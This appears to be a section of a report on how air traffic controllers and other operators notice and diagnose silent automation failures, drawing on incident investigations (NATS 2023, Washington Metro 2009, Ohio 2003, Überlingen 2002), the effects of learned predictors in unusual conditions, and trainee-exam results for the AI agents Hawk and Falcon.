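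Shorrock and Straeter note that when a failure sets off hundreds of alarms, people tend to do nothing until they understand the situation better, and by then it may be too late. Nuclear plants have responded with symptom-based procedures. An ordinary procedure covers a named event, such as the loss of the radar that supplies aircraft identities and heights, so the operator has to identify the event before she can use it. A symptom-based procedure starts from what she can see, such as an aircraft on the screen that is not following its instructions, and guides her to suitable actions while the cause is still unclear. Only two of the centres that Shorrock and Straeter visited had any procedures to help controllers deal with failures of their own systems.

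### When the obvious action makes things worse

Telling one crew to descend worked because the labels were right. Suppose instead that both labels show 35,000 feet but one aircraft is really at 34,000. The conflict-prediction tool has the correct height from another source and gives no warning, because there is no conflict. As before, the controller sees two aircraft labelled at the same height and no warning. She tells the crew that really is at 35,000 feet to descend to 34,000, which removes the 1,000 feet of separation.

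Labels can also show the wrong callsign. Shorrock and Straeter discuss experiences at three centres, and controllers at all three had seen problems with the system that matches each aircraft's transponder code to its callsign. Sometimes two aircraft appeared to switch positions. If the controller then instructs the aircraft she wants to move, a different one may carry out the instruction while the original conflict continues. That may be her first sign that the labels are wrong.

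The table shows how two ordinary responses would work when the controller sees a conflict that her tool has not reported. It assumes she has checked the new height or heading against the other traffic on her screen.

| What is wrong | Tell one crew to descend 1,000 feet | Turn one aircraft to pass behind the other |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has lost track of an aircraft | Separates the pair | Separates the pair |
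| One displayed height is wrong | May put both aircraft at the same height | Separates the pair |
| One of the pair has swapped labels with a third aircraft | May move the wrong aircraft | May move the wrong aircraft |

If the supervisor doubts the displayed heights, a turn is safer than a change of height because it doesn't depend on them. If she doubts the identities, neither instruction is reliable. She therefore needs to know which information she can still trust, but that takes much less than a full diagnosis. She can ask each crew for its height, or ask a pilot to send an identifying signal that makes the aircraft stand out on her screen. Both checks work even if she doesn't know why the label is wrong.

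Whether the controller should check before acting depends on how much time is available. Suppose that an instruction to descend, given without checking, works 95 per cent of the time if it comes soon enough, and that a 30-second check raises this to 99.9 per cent. With the response times assumed above, acting at once fails for about 12 per cent of head-on pairs first visible at 80 miles, and checking first fails for more than 17 per cent, because more of the instructions come too late. If the pairs are visible at 120 miles, acting at once fails for 5 per cent and checking first for about 0.1 per cent. The controller should therefore act immediately at 80 miles and check first at 120, even though the fault is the same.

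A hasty diagnosis can be worse than none. Shorrock and Straeter describe research on operators who settle on an explanation too early, then accept evidence that supports it and reject evidence that does not. Operators can also confuse a fault in the system that reports on the process with a fault in the process itself. The controller makes this mistake when she trusts the wrong height.

The fallback may have its own problems. At one centre, controllers who lose the combined picture from several radars can switch to a single radar, but in that mode aircraft entering the sector do not appear in the usual way and the conflict alert does not work. As at LaGuardia, controllers then cannot take the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no conflict. Switching to a duplicate computer does not help if it runs the same faulty software.

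### Eurocontrol's recovery tool

Shorrock and Straeter's report accompanies the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT), which a group can use to work out in advance how controllers and engineers would recover from a failure. RAFT follows the failure through several stages, which we can illustrate with the conflict-prediction tool.

The group begins with the cause, such as an engineer's mistake during an update. This leads to a technical failure, in which the program drops an aircraft, and then to a missing warning, which RAFT calls a functional disturbance. Next come the effects on safety and workload, and the exposure, meaning how long the hazard lasts and how many aircraft it affects. Recovery consists of detecting the problem, interpreting or diagnosing it, and dealing with it. The controller deals with it by keeping the traffic safe, and the engineer by repairing the system. Both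 then check whether their actions worked or had side effects. If recovery has failed, they try again if there is time. Otherwise, the result is an incident.

Eight groups of contextual factors can influence every stage:

- workload and the complexity of the traffic
- communication between pilots and controllers
- procedures and documentation
- training and experience
- the design of displays and controls
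- personal factors, such as fatigue and excessive trust
- social and team factors
- logistics, including staffing and maintenance.

The risk continues after the controller has separated the first pair of aircraft. Until somebody diagnoses and repairs the tool, it can miss more conflicts, and the controller has limited time to notice and resolve each one.

The report draws on published research and on interviews with 31 people at four European centres, though it set aside one interview, with a military controller. Nearly half of the interviewees were engineers or technical managers. They said that duplicate equipment usually takes over before a failure affects controllers, and the controllers said that no system failure had led to a loss of separation. This testimony is encouraging, but it comes from a small group, and people can't report failures they never noticed. Shorrock and Straeter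 themselves expected a growing proportion of future failures to involve subtly wrong data rather than a total loss of equipment.

The interviews also suggest why diagnosis can be slow even with good engineers. At one centre, the official route for reporting a fault ran from the controller to a supervisor, then a system manager, then a technician. Controllers and engineers describe faults in different terms, which slows them down and can introduce errors. Training was also uneven, and one centre told its newer controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible, so it did not train them to handle one.

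RAFT gives designers a sensible list of things that could delay a recovery. But the report on it contains no measured diagnosis times and leaves the testing of its predictions against how people perform in simulators or in service to later work. RAFT can help a group find a step that is likely to be slow, but it can't be used to determine whether the steps will fit within 206 seconds.

### Several problems at once

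Real failures often happen while something else is going wrong. Edwards and Lee asked 12 retired controllers from California about this for NASA in *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*. The controllers first described problems from their own careers, then imagined a sector with 20 aircraft in which the data link to the cockpit failed, a thunderstorm blocked several routes, or both.

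The controllers regarded a single problem as part of the job. They said that small problems building up caused trouble more often than a catastrophic failure did, and one described the combined effect as exponential rather than linear. A simpler explanation may be that the delays add up to more than the time available. A controller with 86 seconds to spare can absorb a 50-second delay from a storm or from a failed data link, but the two together take 100 seconds and make the response late.

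Sudden, unexpected problems were the hardest. When a storm builds gradually, controllers can plan for it while they still have a good picture of the traffic. An equipment failure comes without warning, so they have to rebuild the picture, make a new plan and keep aircraft apart at the same time.

Edwards and Lee also describe "functional failure", in which a tool still works but no longer serves its purpose. In a thunderstorm, for example, controllers said they would have to stop sending routes by data link and talk to the pilots directly. The tool would then stop saving them work just as the storm gave them more. There may be no obvious sign of this, and a diagnosis would not help, because there would be nothing wrong with the data link itself. The danger is greatest if the service has set its traffic levels on the assumption that the tool is saving controllers work.

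One interviewee said that when equipment fails, the first task is to make sure that all aircraft are separated, and the next is to get them out of the sector as quickly as possible. More generally, the controllers described gaining time and space by holding traffic back, leaving larger gaps or borrowing airspace from a neighbour. These strategies can both lengthen the time budget and reduce the work to be done within it. These are recollections from a small group of volunteers, so they can't show how often problems combine or how much time such strategies gain. But they are consistent with the European interviews, in which controllers also dealt with the traffic before the cause of the problem.

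### Measured times

Experiments have timed some of the steps, but these studies did not measure how long it takes to judge the cause of a failure. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, came close to doing so in a NASA simulation with eight retired controllers. In one condition, the radar screen hid all the traffic until a program detected a conflict, then showed every aircraft with the conflicting pair highlighted. In the other, the controllers watched the traffic and pressed a key when they found a conflict themselves.

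When the program found the conflict, the controllers issued an instruction within 30 seconds of detection in 49 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when they found it themselves. In denser traffic, the figures were 51 and 64 per cent. This fits the idea that people who search for conflicts already understand much of what they need to resolve them. However, the study reports no statistical test of the difference, which may have other causes. The labels of the hidden traffic sometimes overlapped when it reappeared, which may have slowed the controllers. They may also have pressed the key late when they found a conflict themselves.

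The program was working correctly throughout, so the controllers had no failure to diagnose. Even so, about half of their responses to its alerts took more than 30 seconds, nearly twice the total time available in the runway example. They might have been faster under pressure, since they rarely had less than 200 seconds left before a loss of separation when they responded. Some also waited until an aircraft had entered their sector before giving it an instruction, which might have lengthened their response times.

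Shorrock and Straeter describe a 2001 experiment by Low and Donohoe as a rare study of recovery from failure in air traffic management. Controllers handled simulated London traffic while either the whole radar picture or the aircraft's callsigns and heights disappeared. After losing the callsigns and heights, they searched the screen more slowly and concentrated on the area around Heathrow and Gatwick, giving little or no attention to the rest. After losing the whole picture, they kept scanning the blank screen for a while as if the aircraft were still there. They became less accurate about where the aircraft were as the failures went on. A controller who spends time on a diagnosis therefore also has a less accurate picture of the traffic by the end of it.

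These failures were obvious, and the account doesn't include how long it took to work out their cause. There seem to be few measurements of how long controllers take to diagnose a tool that fails silently. In 1998, the Council called for studies of how quickly people respond to improbable emergencies. It recognized that simulator results would need careful adjustment, because participants know that something improbable might happen.

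## How long did it take to understand past failures?

Experimenters have rarely timed a diagnosis, but official investigators sometimes reconstruct one minute by minute. They have published such detailed accounts of four failures: a British flight-planning system in 2023, a train-detection circuit in Washington in 2009, an American power company's alarm software in 2003 and a Swiss control centre's conflict alert in 2002. Finding the technical cause took hours in the British case and weeks or longer in the two American cases. In the Swiss case, the technicians knew the cause from the start. Slow diagnosis did most of the harm only in Britain, where it disrupted travel but caused no reported safety incident. In the other three cases, the people on duty did not notice in time that part of their equipment had stopped working. All four failures involved conventional software or equipment, not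 machine-learning models.

### Britain, 2023: one flight plan

At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a NATS program received the flight plan of an airliner going from Los Angeles to Paris. The program identified which part of each route lay in UK airspace and passed it on for display to controllers. About 20 seconds later, both the program and its backup had shut down.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains why the system failed. Flight plans identify points on a route by short codes, and some points share a code. The program found where the flight would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them to the airline's original plan. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan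 contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

The program treated this as a sign of corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false information from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected too.

Staff knew immediately that automatic processing had stopped, but they could not see why. The flight plan that caused the shutdown was still at the front of a queue in a separate message system, which sent it again whenever the flight-plan program reconnected, so every restart ended in another shutdown. An engineer who examined only the flight-plan program would not have found the cause.

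| Time | Since the failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | The program and its backup shut down |
| 08:59 | 0:27 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 09:06 | 0:34 | NATS contacts an on-call specialist, who works remotely |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | The specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:00 | 2:28 | Flight restrictions begin |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | NATS contacts a design expert |
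| 12:32 | 4:00 | The stored flight data runs out |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | NATS speaks to the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | 4:26 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the message |
| 14:27 | 5:55 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last restrictions end |

The diagnosis took 4 hours and 26 minutes, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, needed only the last 19 minutes. NATS spent the rest working through its own levels of support in order, including 95 minutes waiting for the specialist to reach the site. The manufacturer's engineers understood how the two systems interacted, whereas NATS's engineers understood them only separately. The design expert did not recognise the fault message, the documentation did not clearly show which systems were connected, and no single manager was in charge of the incident.

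The word "identified" caused confusion. Gatwick Airport recorded that NATS confirmed at 11:40 that it had identified the fault. That was 78 minutes before the manufacturer found a way to isolate the message. NATS may have meant only that it knew which system had failed.

NATS controllers could keep working because their computers hold the next four hours of flight data. But stored data becomes less accurate as flights change speed, height or route, and NATS estimates that staff can keep up with the changes by hand for only about two hours. They can enter about 60 flight plans an hour, compared with the 800 that the program typically handles at busy times. NATS therefore had about two hours to solve the problem without restricting traffic, and about four before the stored data ran out. It did not solve it within either limit, and restricted traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from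 about 12:30 and 30 from 13:00.

An earlier call to the manufacturer would probably have prevented most of the disruption from a failure that affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. NATS contacted its own specialist at 9:06. If it had also called the manufacturer then, and the manufacturer had found the solution in 30 minutes, the repair could have started at 9:36. The repair took 89 minutes that afternoon, so at the same pace processing would have resumed at 11:05, about when the restrictions began. The manufacturer might have needed more than 30 minutes, because NATS's engineers later helped it by ruling out several causes.

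Understanding the failure sooner would not have made the day noticeably safer. NATS reported no safety incidents as a direct result of the failure, because it could safely restrict traffic without diagnosing the cause.

It took much longer to learn why the program was vulnerable. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version and found a check that would have set the plan aside for a person to handle and continued processing the others. The manufacturer's 2021 rewrite had left the check out, and NATS had not known it existed. The review panel, which had already finished its report, added the discovery in July. The Civil Aviation Authority published the final report that November, more than 14 months after the failure.

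### Washington, 2009: a train that disappeared

The Washington Metro detects trains with track circuits. Equipment sends an electrical signal along a section of rail to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, the system treats the section as vacant. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied. Many faults, such as a broken wire, also stop the signal. These faults are safe because they make an empty section look occupied, and trains wait unnecessarily. A fault is dangerous if it gives the receiver a signal when a train is present.

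On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced part of a circuit near Fort Totten station and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), at the higher power an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter leaked through the equipment rack into the receiver, where it imitated the normal signal. For the next five days, the circuit failed to detect almost every train that entered it.

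Nobody reported a problem, because the trains kept moving. The system sends speed commands only to trains it has detected, so each undetected train received an effective speed command of zero and began to slow. Its momentum carried it into the next section, where the system detected it again and sent normal commands. To the drivers, this looked like a routine adjustment to the traffic ahead.

On the afternoon of 22 June, one train entered the section at about 25 mph because of congestion, and stopped completely inside it. The system then treated the section as empty and commanded the train behind to accelerate to 55 mph. At first, a curve in the track and a fence blocked that train's operator from seeing the stopped train. She applied the emergency brake but could not stop in time, and the trains collided about 48 seconds after the speed command returned. She and eight other people died.

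The Board doubted that the operator could have suspected the automation any earlier. Her train had stopped for traffic and started again, as was ordinary in the rush hour, and the system had been reliable. The Board cited the engine-monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh as evidence that people often fail to detect faults in automation they trust. But the curve in the track is enough to explain her late response, because even a perfectly sceptical operator would have had little reason to suspect a fault until the other train came into view.

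Staff in the control centre had a map of the line on their screens and an alarm for track circuits that behaved oddly. Each week, the software raised about 5,000 alarms for circuits that showed a train where there was none and about 3,000 for circuits that failed to show an expected train, or one alarm every 76 seconds across the whole network. Metro classed these alarms as minor, and the software deleted any that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds. Metro could have removed more than half of them by repairing about 100 of its 3,000 circuits.

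The software also had a rule for "ghost trains", false images that faulty circuits created on the screen. If every sign of a train disappeared for 30 seconds, the software deleted the image without raising an alarm. It created and deleted more than 1,000 ghosts a week. The rule made the map tidier, but it could also remove a real train from it if the circuits could no longer detect that train.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know about the impending collision or warn either train. It thought the number of alarms would have thoroughly desensitised them. That is plausible, but even an attentive controller would have had little chance of foreseeing the collision, because the screen did not show a train's exact position and had never been meant for preventing collisions.

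Maintenance staff had five days and much better information. The crew that replaced the part saw the circuit "bobbing", or flickering between occupied and vacant, and watched two trains pass before leaving. The crew leader said the circuit had detected the first train, but the recorded data shows it had not. Metro opened a work order that morning, but nobody acted on it before the collision. Other technicians tested the circuit by laying a wire across the rails to imitate a train's wheels, but only near one end, where the circuit still worked. When investigators later laid the wire in the middle, the circuit did not detect it.

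Metro's engineers had known about this possibility for four years. In June 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect a stopped train, then another minutes later. The operators of the following trains saw the danger and braked, stopping about 50 and 20 feet short by their own estimates. About an hour and a half later, an engineer happened to overhear someone mention the incident. He and two colleagues found the faulty circuit in the recorded data and immediately arranged for only one train at a time to enter that stretch of line, even though they did not yet know what was wrong with the circuit.

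Engineers investigating the Rosslyn track circuit suspected a short between two cables and replaced every component, but they did not find the cause at the time. In August 2009, tests on the old parts revealed the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten. The diagnosis had taken more than four years, and records showed that the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988.

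The engineers had nonetheless devised two good ways to catch the fault: testing the middle of the circuit as well as the end, and running a program that searched past data for trains the system had stopped detecting. The program looked for sections of track that became vacant less than three seconds after the next section became occupied, because even a short train would take longer than that to cross from one to the other. But none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about the improved test, and Metro could find no records of the monthly searches that the engineers had recommended.

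If the right people had understood the failure earlier, they would therefore almost certainly have prevented the collision. The train's operator had well under a minute to act, but the maintenance staff had five days. Knowing that the circuit was failing to detect trains, even without knowing about the oscillation, would have given the staff enough reason to keep trains apart there, as the engineers had done at Rosslyn.

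### Ohio, 2003: alarms that stopped

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working, and the operators received no notice of the failure. They relied on alarms to learn when a power line had disconnected, so without new alarms, the grid appeared to be running normally.

The main computer failed at 2:41. A backup took over, but the alarm program moved to it still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The company's computer staff got automatic notices of these failures. By 3:08 they had restarted the main computer and believed it was working normally. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through, and the operators did not know there was a reason to check.

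Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. People at neighbouring companies phoned to ask about signs of trouble, but the operators, whose own screens did not show the changes, at first discounted the reports. At about 3:42 an operator told the computer staff that the alarms seemed to have stopped, 88 minutes after they actually did. The regional coordinator, which oversaw the grid across several states, could not correct FirstEnergy's mistaken view of the grid. Its own analysis program had been out of action for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had fixed a problem and forgotten to turn the program's automatic runs back on.

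A fourth line disconnected just before 4:06, and within about eight minutes the failure spread across the region. The official *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some areas of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Engineers took weeks to find the bug. It was a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program use the same data at almost the same moment. The wider inquiry took longer, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) went to the American president and the Canadian prime minister seven and a half months after the blackout.

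The operators needed to know that afternoon that the alarms had stopped, but finding the bug would have made little difference to them. If they had known about the alarms, they could have checked the lines by other means, taken the phone calls more seriously and, if necessary, cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron to relieve the remaining lines. Investigators estimated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts early enough, or about 2.4 per cent of what the region lost, might have prevented the cascade.

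Investigators can model the effect of such a cut on the grid more confidently than they can say whether the operators would have ordered it. Operators who had just discovered that their alarms had failed might have hesitated to take a step as drastic as cutting off a large part of two cities. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report from the council that set reliability standards for the grid, classed every cause it identified as a necessary condition and judged the causes preventable before that day. On that view, the alarm failure was one of several things that had to go wrong, and better tree-cutting could have prevented the blackout even if nobody had noticed that failure.

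### Überlingen, 2002: a controller nobody told

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for the airspace. One was working at two positions while his colleague rested, which was customary there at night.

Technicians were doing maintenance on the centre's computers, and the radar was running in a reduced mode that did not show the visual conflict alert. The technicians had also shut down the main telephone connection to neighbouring centres, and the backup line had a fault. The controller knew that work was going on, but nobody had explained to him which functions would be unavailable. His screen looked much as it would have if the alert had been working and there had been no conflict.

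The controller was also dealing with a delayed flight to Friedrichshafen and repeatedly tried to phone the airport there. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he noticed the conflict and told the Russian crew to descend. An audible alert still worked and sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room reported hearing it.

Controllers at the German centre in Karlsruhe saw a warning on their own system about two minutes before the collision. They tried to phone Zurich but could not get through. Their warning suggests that a working visual alert would have given the Zurich controller about two minutes to act instead of 43 seconds. In that time, even a slow response could have separated the aircraft.

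Meanwhile, the collision-avoidance systems on board told the cargo crew to descend and the Russian crew to climb, but the Russian crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. He did not know about the conflicting instructions. If the Russian crew had climbed, the aircraft would very probably have missed each other despite his late response.

It is harder to say whether telling him about the missing alert would have been enough. He might have called his colleague back or watched the two aircraft more closely. Or he might have accepted the risk, since there was little traffic and working alone was normal. Telling him would have given him a reason to be more careful, but not the specific warning that a working alert would have given.

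### Noticing and diagnosing

The times below run from the start of the failure unless the table says otherwise.

| | Britain, 2023 | Washington, 2009 | Ohio, 2003 | Überlingen, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Flight-plan program and its backup | Circuit that detects trains | Alarm software | Visual conflict alert and telephone lines |
| What staff could see | An alarm and a program that would not restart | A flickering circuit among thousands of routine alarms | A screen with no new alarms | A screen with no warning |
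| When they noticed the failure | At once | Metro saw the flicker the same day, but not the missing trains until after the collision | After 88 minutes | The controller apparently never learned that the visual alert was off |
| When someone knew the cause | After 4 hours 26 minutes | About six weeks after the collision | After weeks | Technicians knew from the start |
| Time available | About 2 hours before restrictions, 4 before the data ran out | Five days for maintenance staff, under a minute for the train's operator | Just under 2 hours before the cascade | About 2 minutes from when a working alert would have appeared |
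| Would earlier understanding have helped? | Yes, with delays but not with safety | Almost certainly | Probably, if operators had acted on it | Possibly |

Staff on duty took longest to diagnose the British failure, but it was also the only one they noticed immediately. It was the least dangerous too, partly by design. The program stopped and raised an alarm when its data made no sense, which turned a possible hidden error into an obvious outage. However, this also meant that one bad plan halted the processing of every other plan. The panel thought the designers should have found a way to set such data aside, and the 2018 version shows that this was possible.

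In the other cases, people took the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong. This was usually reasonable, but, as at LaGuardia, they could not tell when the lack of a warning was not evidence of safety.

Engineers can design some systems so that silence signals a failure. A common method is a heartbeat, a message that a program sends at regular intervals to confirm it is still running. A second program raises an alarm if the messages stop. If FirstEnergy's alarm software had sent one every minute, the operators could have learned of its failure in a minute or two instead of 88. A heartbeat would not have helped in Washington, because the track circuit kept running but gave wrong readings. Catching that fault required checking the readings against something else, such as the fact that trains do not vanish between stations. Metro's search program made this check, but on past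 data.

### Backups that shared the fault

NATS's two copies of the flight-plan program had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, which protected against a fire or a broken component. But both copies ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so the backup gave no protection against a flight plan that the first copy could not process. NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to protect against hardware failure.

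A small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose each of two computers fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if one failure in ten comes from software or data they share, both will fail about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. A third identical computer would hardly improve this, because the shared fault would stop it as well.

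Different software for the backup would help, but it is expensive to write, test and connect. NATS uses different software in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that does so for flight plans. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel recommended that NATS review which systems have different software and explain why, but did not tell it to write a second program.

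In Ohio, the backup inherited the stalled program from the main computer. In Zurich, by contrast, the main telephone line was down for maintenance and the backup had a separate fault, so the Karlsruhe controllers could not get through. The remedy there would have been to test the backup before switching off the main line, rather than to build the backup differently.

The same fault can mislead both an automated system and the person supervising it. In Washington, the system that kept trains apart and the map in the control centre both got their information from the track circuits. A controller who checked the automation against the map would have been relying on the same faulty source. For an independent check, she would have needed other evidence, such as a radio call to the train, and she had no reason to make one.

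### People who already knew

In every case, someone outside the control room had useful knowledge. The manufacturer's engineers understood the two British systems, Metro's engineers knew how a circuit could fail to detect a train, FirstEnergy's computer staff knew a server had failed, and the Zurich technicians knew the visual alert was off. The time it took to understand a failure therefore depended heavily on who talked to whom.

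Communication failed for different reasons. In Britain, staff asked for help but contacted the best-informed people last. In Ohio and Zurich, the people with the knowledge probably did not realise how much it mattered to the people at the screens. A technician sees a restarted computer as a solved problem, but an operator needs to know whether the alarms work. A procedure that fixes one of these problems would not necessarily fix the other. Calling the manufacturer sooner helps only after staff have noticed a failure, while a duty to tell controllers about lost functions also protects those who have not noticed.

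More warnings do not always help. British airlines and airports wanted to hear about possible trouble earlier, but NATS worried that precautionary warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented. Metro's 8,000 alarms a week are an example of too many warnings. A warning that specifies the lost function and what to do instead seems more useful than a general report of a computer fault.

### What a case report can prove

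Investigators can establish the order of events with some confidence when computers and recorders logged the times, but they are less able to establish what people thought. The Metro crew leader said, perhaps sincerely, that she remembered the circuit detecting a train that the data shows it missed.

Case reports cannot show how often such failures do harm, because investigators mostly study the ones that did. After the 2009 collision, Metro tested 1,482 of its circuits and found another 82 with the same type of oscillation as at Fort Totten, though it judged the signal strong enough to need correction in only eight. The Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains for more than 16 years before two near-collisions drew attention to it. An estimate of the danger based on the collision alone would omit those uneventful years, which on their own might have made the fault seem harmless.

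For the same reason, we can learn little from these cases about whether automation made the services less safe overall. The British program had handled more than 15 million flight plans without this problem occurring, and the reports do not estimate how many mistakes people would have made doing the same work by hand. We also cannot average the four diagnosis times to predict the next one. They come from different industries, and they depend on when we start counting and how deep a cause we look for, as shown by the British case, where it took ten months to discover the missing check.

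Hindsight also makes the right action look more obvious than it was. Investigators now know which of Metro's thousands of alarms mattered and which possible cause of the NATS failure was the real one, but the staff did not know this at the time.

A single case can still disprove a general assurance. Britain's failure showed that a duplicate system is not always enough to keep a service running, and Überlingen showed that controllers do not always know when one of their warnings is off. An air traffic service that relies on a duplicate system, or on controllers knowing when a warning is off, needs evidence about its own equipment and staff.

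## What changes when the part that fails is a learned model?

The official reports on the collisions and outages described earlier mention no learned model among the equipment that failed. We can conclude little from this about how safe learned models are, because these cases are not a survey of all accidents and control rooms have used few such systems so far. To judge how well a supervisor would cope when a learned model fails, we have to consider how these models work and look at evidence from related systems.

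### Errors that look like answers

An engineer writes the formula in a rule-based conflict alert. A learned predictor also contains a formula, but training software adjusts its numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs match past traffic, so nobody decides what the predictor should do in a particular wind.

A learned model can fail without producing an error that a supervisor would notice. The British flight-plan program shut down when it calculated that a flight would leave UK airspace before entering it. A learned model usually doesn't run into such a contradiction. It returns an ordinary-looking number for any input in the right format, including traffic or weather unlike anything in its training data. No part has broken, so there is no fault code, and a heartbeat signal would still show that the program was running.

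Many learned models also produce a confidence score. The score can be accurate on average and still mislead, because developers fit and check it on past cases. If those cases include few days with a particular wind, the score may stay high on such a day while the predictions get worse.

Errors can therefore cluster. Suppose a prediction tool misses 1 per cent of conflicts on ordinary days and 50 per cent in a rare wind that occurs one day in 200. Its overall miss rate is about 1.2 per cent, which looks excellent. Suppose, as before, that an unaided controller misses 5 per cent of conflicts and a supervisor fails to catch half of those the tool misses. Together, the tool and supervisor miss 0.5 per cent of conflicts on ordinary days but 25 per cent in the rare wind, five times the unaided controller's rate.

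### A conflict predictor in an unusual wind

The two airliners in the earlier example are at 35,000 feet on tracks that cross at a right angle. One is 80 miles from the crossing point and the other 84, and each covers 8 miles a minute. The nearer one is flying east. The jet stream, a band of strong high-altitude wind, usually lies just ahead of it and speeds eastbound aircraft up to 9 miles a minute. A predictor trained on years of such flights adds this extra speed to its forecast. Today the jet stream has moved away, the air is nearly still, and the aircraft stays at 8.

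The pair will pass 2.8 miles apart. The predictor calculates 9.6 miles because it predicts that the eastbound aircraft will cross well ahead of the other. It recalculates from the latest radar positions but keeps adding a tailwind that isn't there. Its typical error on past flights was 1.5 miles, and it uses that figure to calculate the chance that the pair will stay at least 5 miles apart. These figures are invented or follow from invented ones.

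| Minutes elapsed | Distance apart now | Predicted closest distance | Stated chance of safe separation | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 miles | 9.6 miles | 99.9% | No |
| 2 | 93 miles | 8.3 miles | 99% | No |
| 4 | 71 miles | 7.0 miles | 91% | No |
| 6 | 48 miles | 5.6 miles | 67% | No |
| 7 | 37 miles | Just under 5 miles | 50% | Yes |
| 8 | 26 miles | 4.3 miles | 32% | Yes |
| 9 | 14 miles | 3.7 miles | 18% | Yes |

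At the start, the controller sees two correct labels and no alert. After two minutes, the eastbound aircraft is 2 miles behind where the predictor had first placed it, but her screen shows only where the aircraft is. By the fourth minute, the predicted distance has fallen by more than 2 miles. A correct prediction hardly changes when two aircraft fly straight at steady speeds, so the drop is a clue, but she would notice it only if her display includes the predicted distance and she remembers the earlier figure.

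At six minutes the aircraft are 48 miles apart at the same height, and a controller checking the traffic herself might well see the conflict. Otherwise she learns of it from the alert at seven minutes. If the instruction and the descent take 75 seconds, as in the head-on example, she has about 100 seconds to judge the situation and choose an action. She would have had more than 500 seconds if the prediction had been correct.

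A hundred seconds is probably enough time to handle one pair of aircraft. In the NASA simulation with retired controllers, about half of the responses to an alert came within 30 seconds. But the predictor makes the same mistake about every eastbound aircraft that day, so several late alerts may come close together. Because each alert looks like any other, the controller resolves the conflict without learning that the predictor was wrong for seven minutes.

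An older tool that extended each aircraft's present speed would have predicted 2.8 miles from the start. But on an ordinary day it would give a false alert for the same pair, because the tailwind would carry the eastbound aircraft safely ahead. The learned predictor is better on most days, so a service might buy it and a controller would come to rely on it.

Once engineers know about the fault, they can retrain the model on more examples of still air. But the update may also change its predictions in other conditions. Suppose the old version missed ten of 1,000 conflicts, all involving eastbound aircraft. The controller had learned to check those aircraft herself, so she caught eight of the ten. The new version misses only five, but they involve aircraft she has no reason to check, and she catches one. The tool now misses half as many conflicts, but the number missed by both the tool and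 the controller has doubled from two to four.

### AI agents in a trainee controller's exam

The British tests of Hawk and Falcon show how hard it can be to see that a machine is controlling traffic unsafely. Neither agent is a learned model, but Carvell and colleagues designed the assessment for any kind of agent. They adapted it from the five-month basic course at NATS, whose content follows the British regulator's requirements. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, they selected the parts of the course that a program could attempt, leaving radio communication and human factors for later.

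Each agent controlled traffic in a fictional sector called Medway for three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched each exercise, graded the agent in each area on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A separate certified assessor then used the reports to judge the agent satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each area.

| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
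|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A trainee must be satisfactory in every area, so neither agent passed. Yet in their comments on safety, the assessors wrote that both kept the aircraft separated. Hawk failed because it gave one unsafe instruction and on six occasions did not ensure separation in the fail-safe way that NATS teaches. A slow pilot or a change in the weather could have brought the aircraft too close together. A supervisor who watched only the distances between aircraft would have seen nothing wrong.

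The judgements seem reasonably reliable. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they graded agents about as consistently as trainees.

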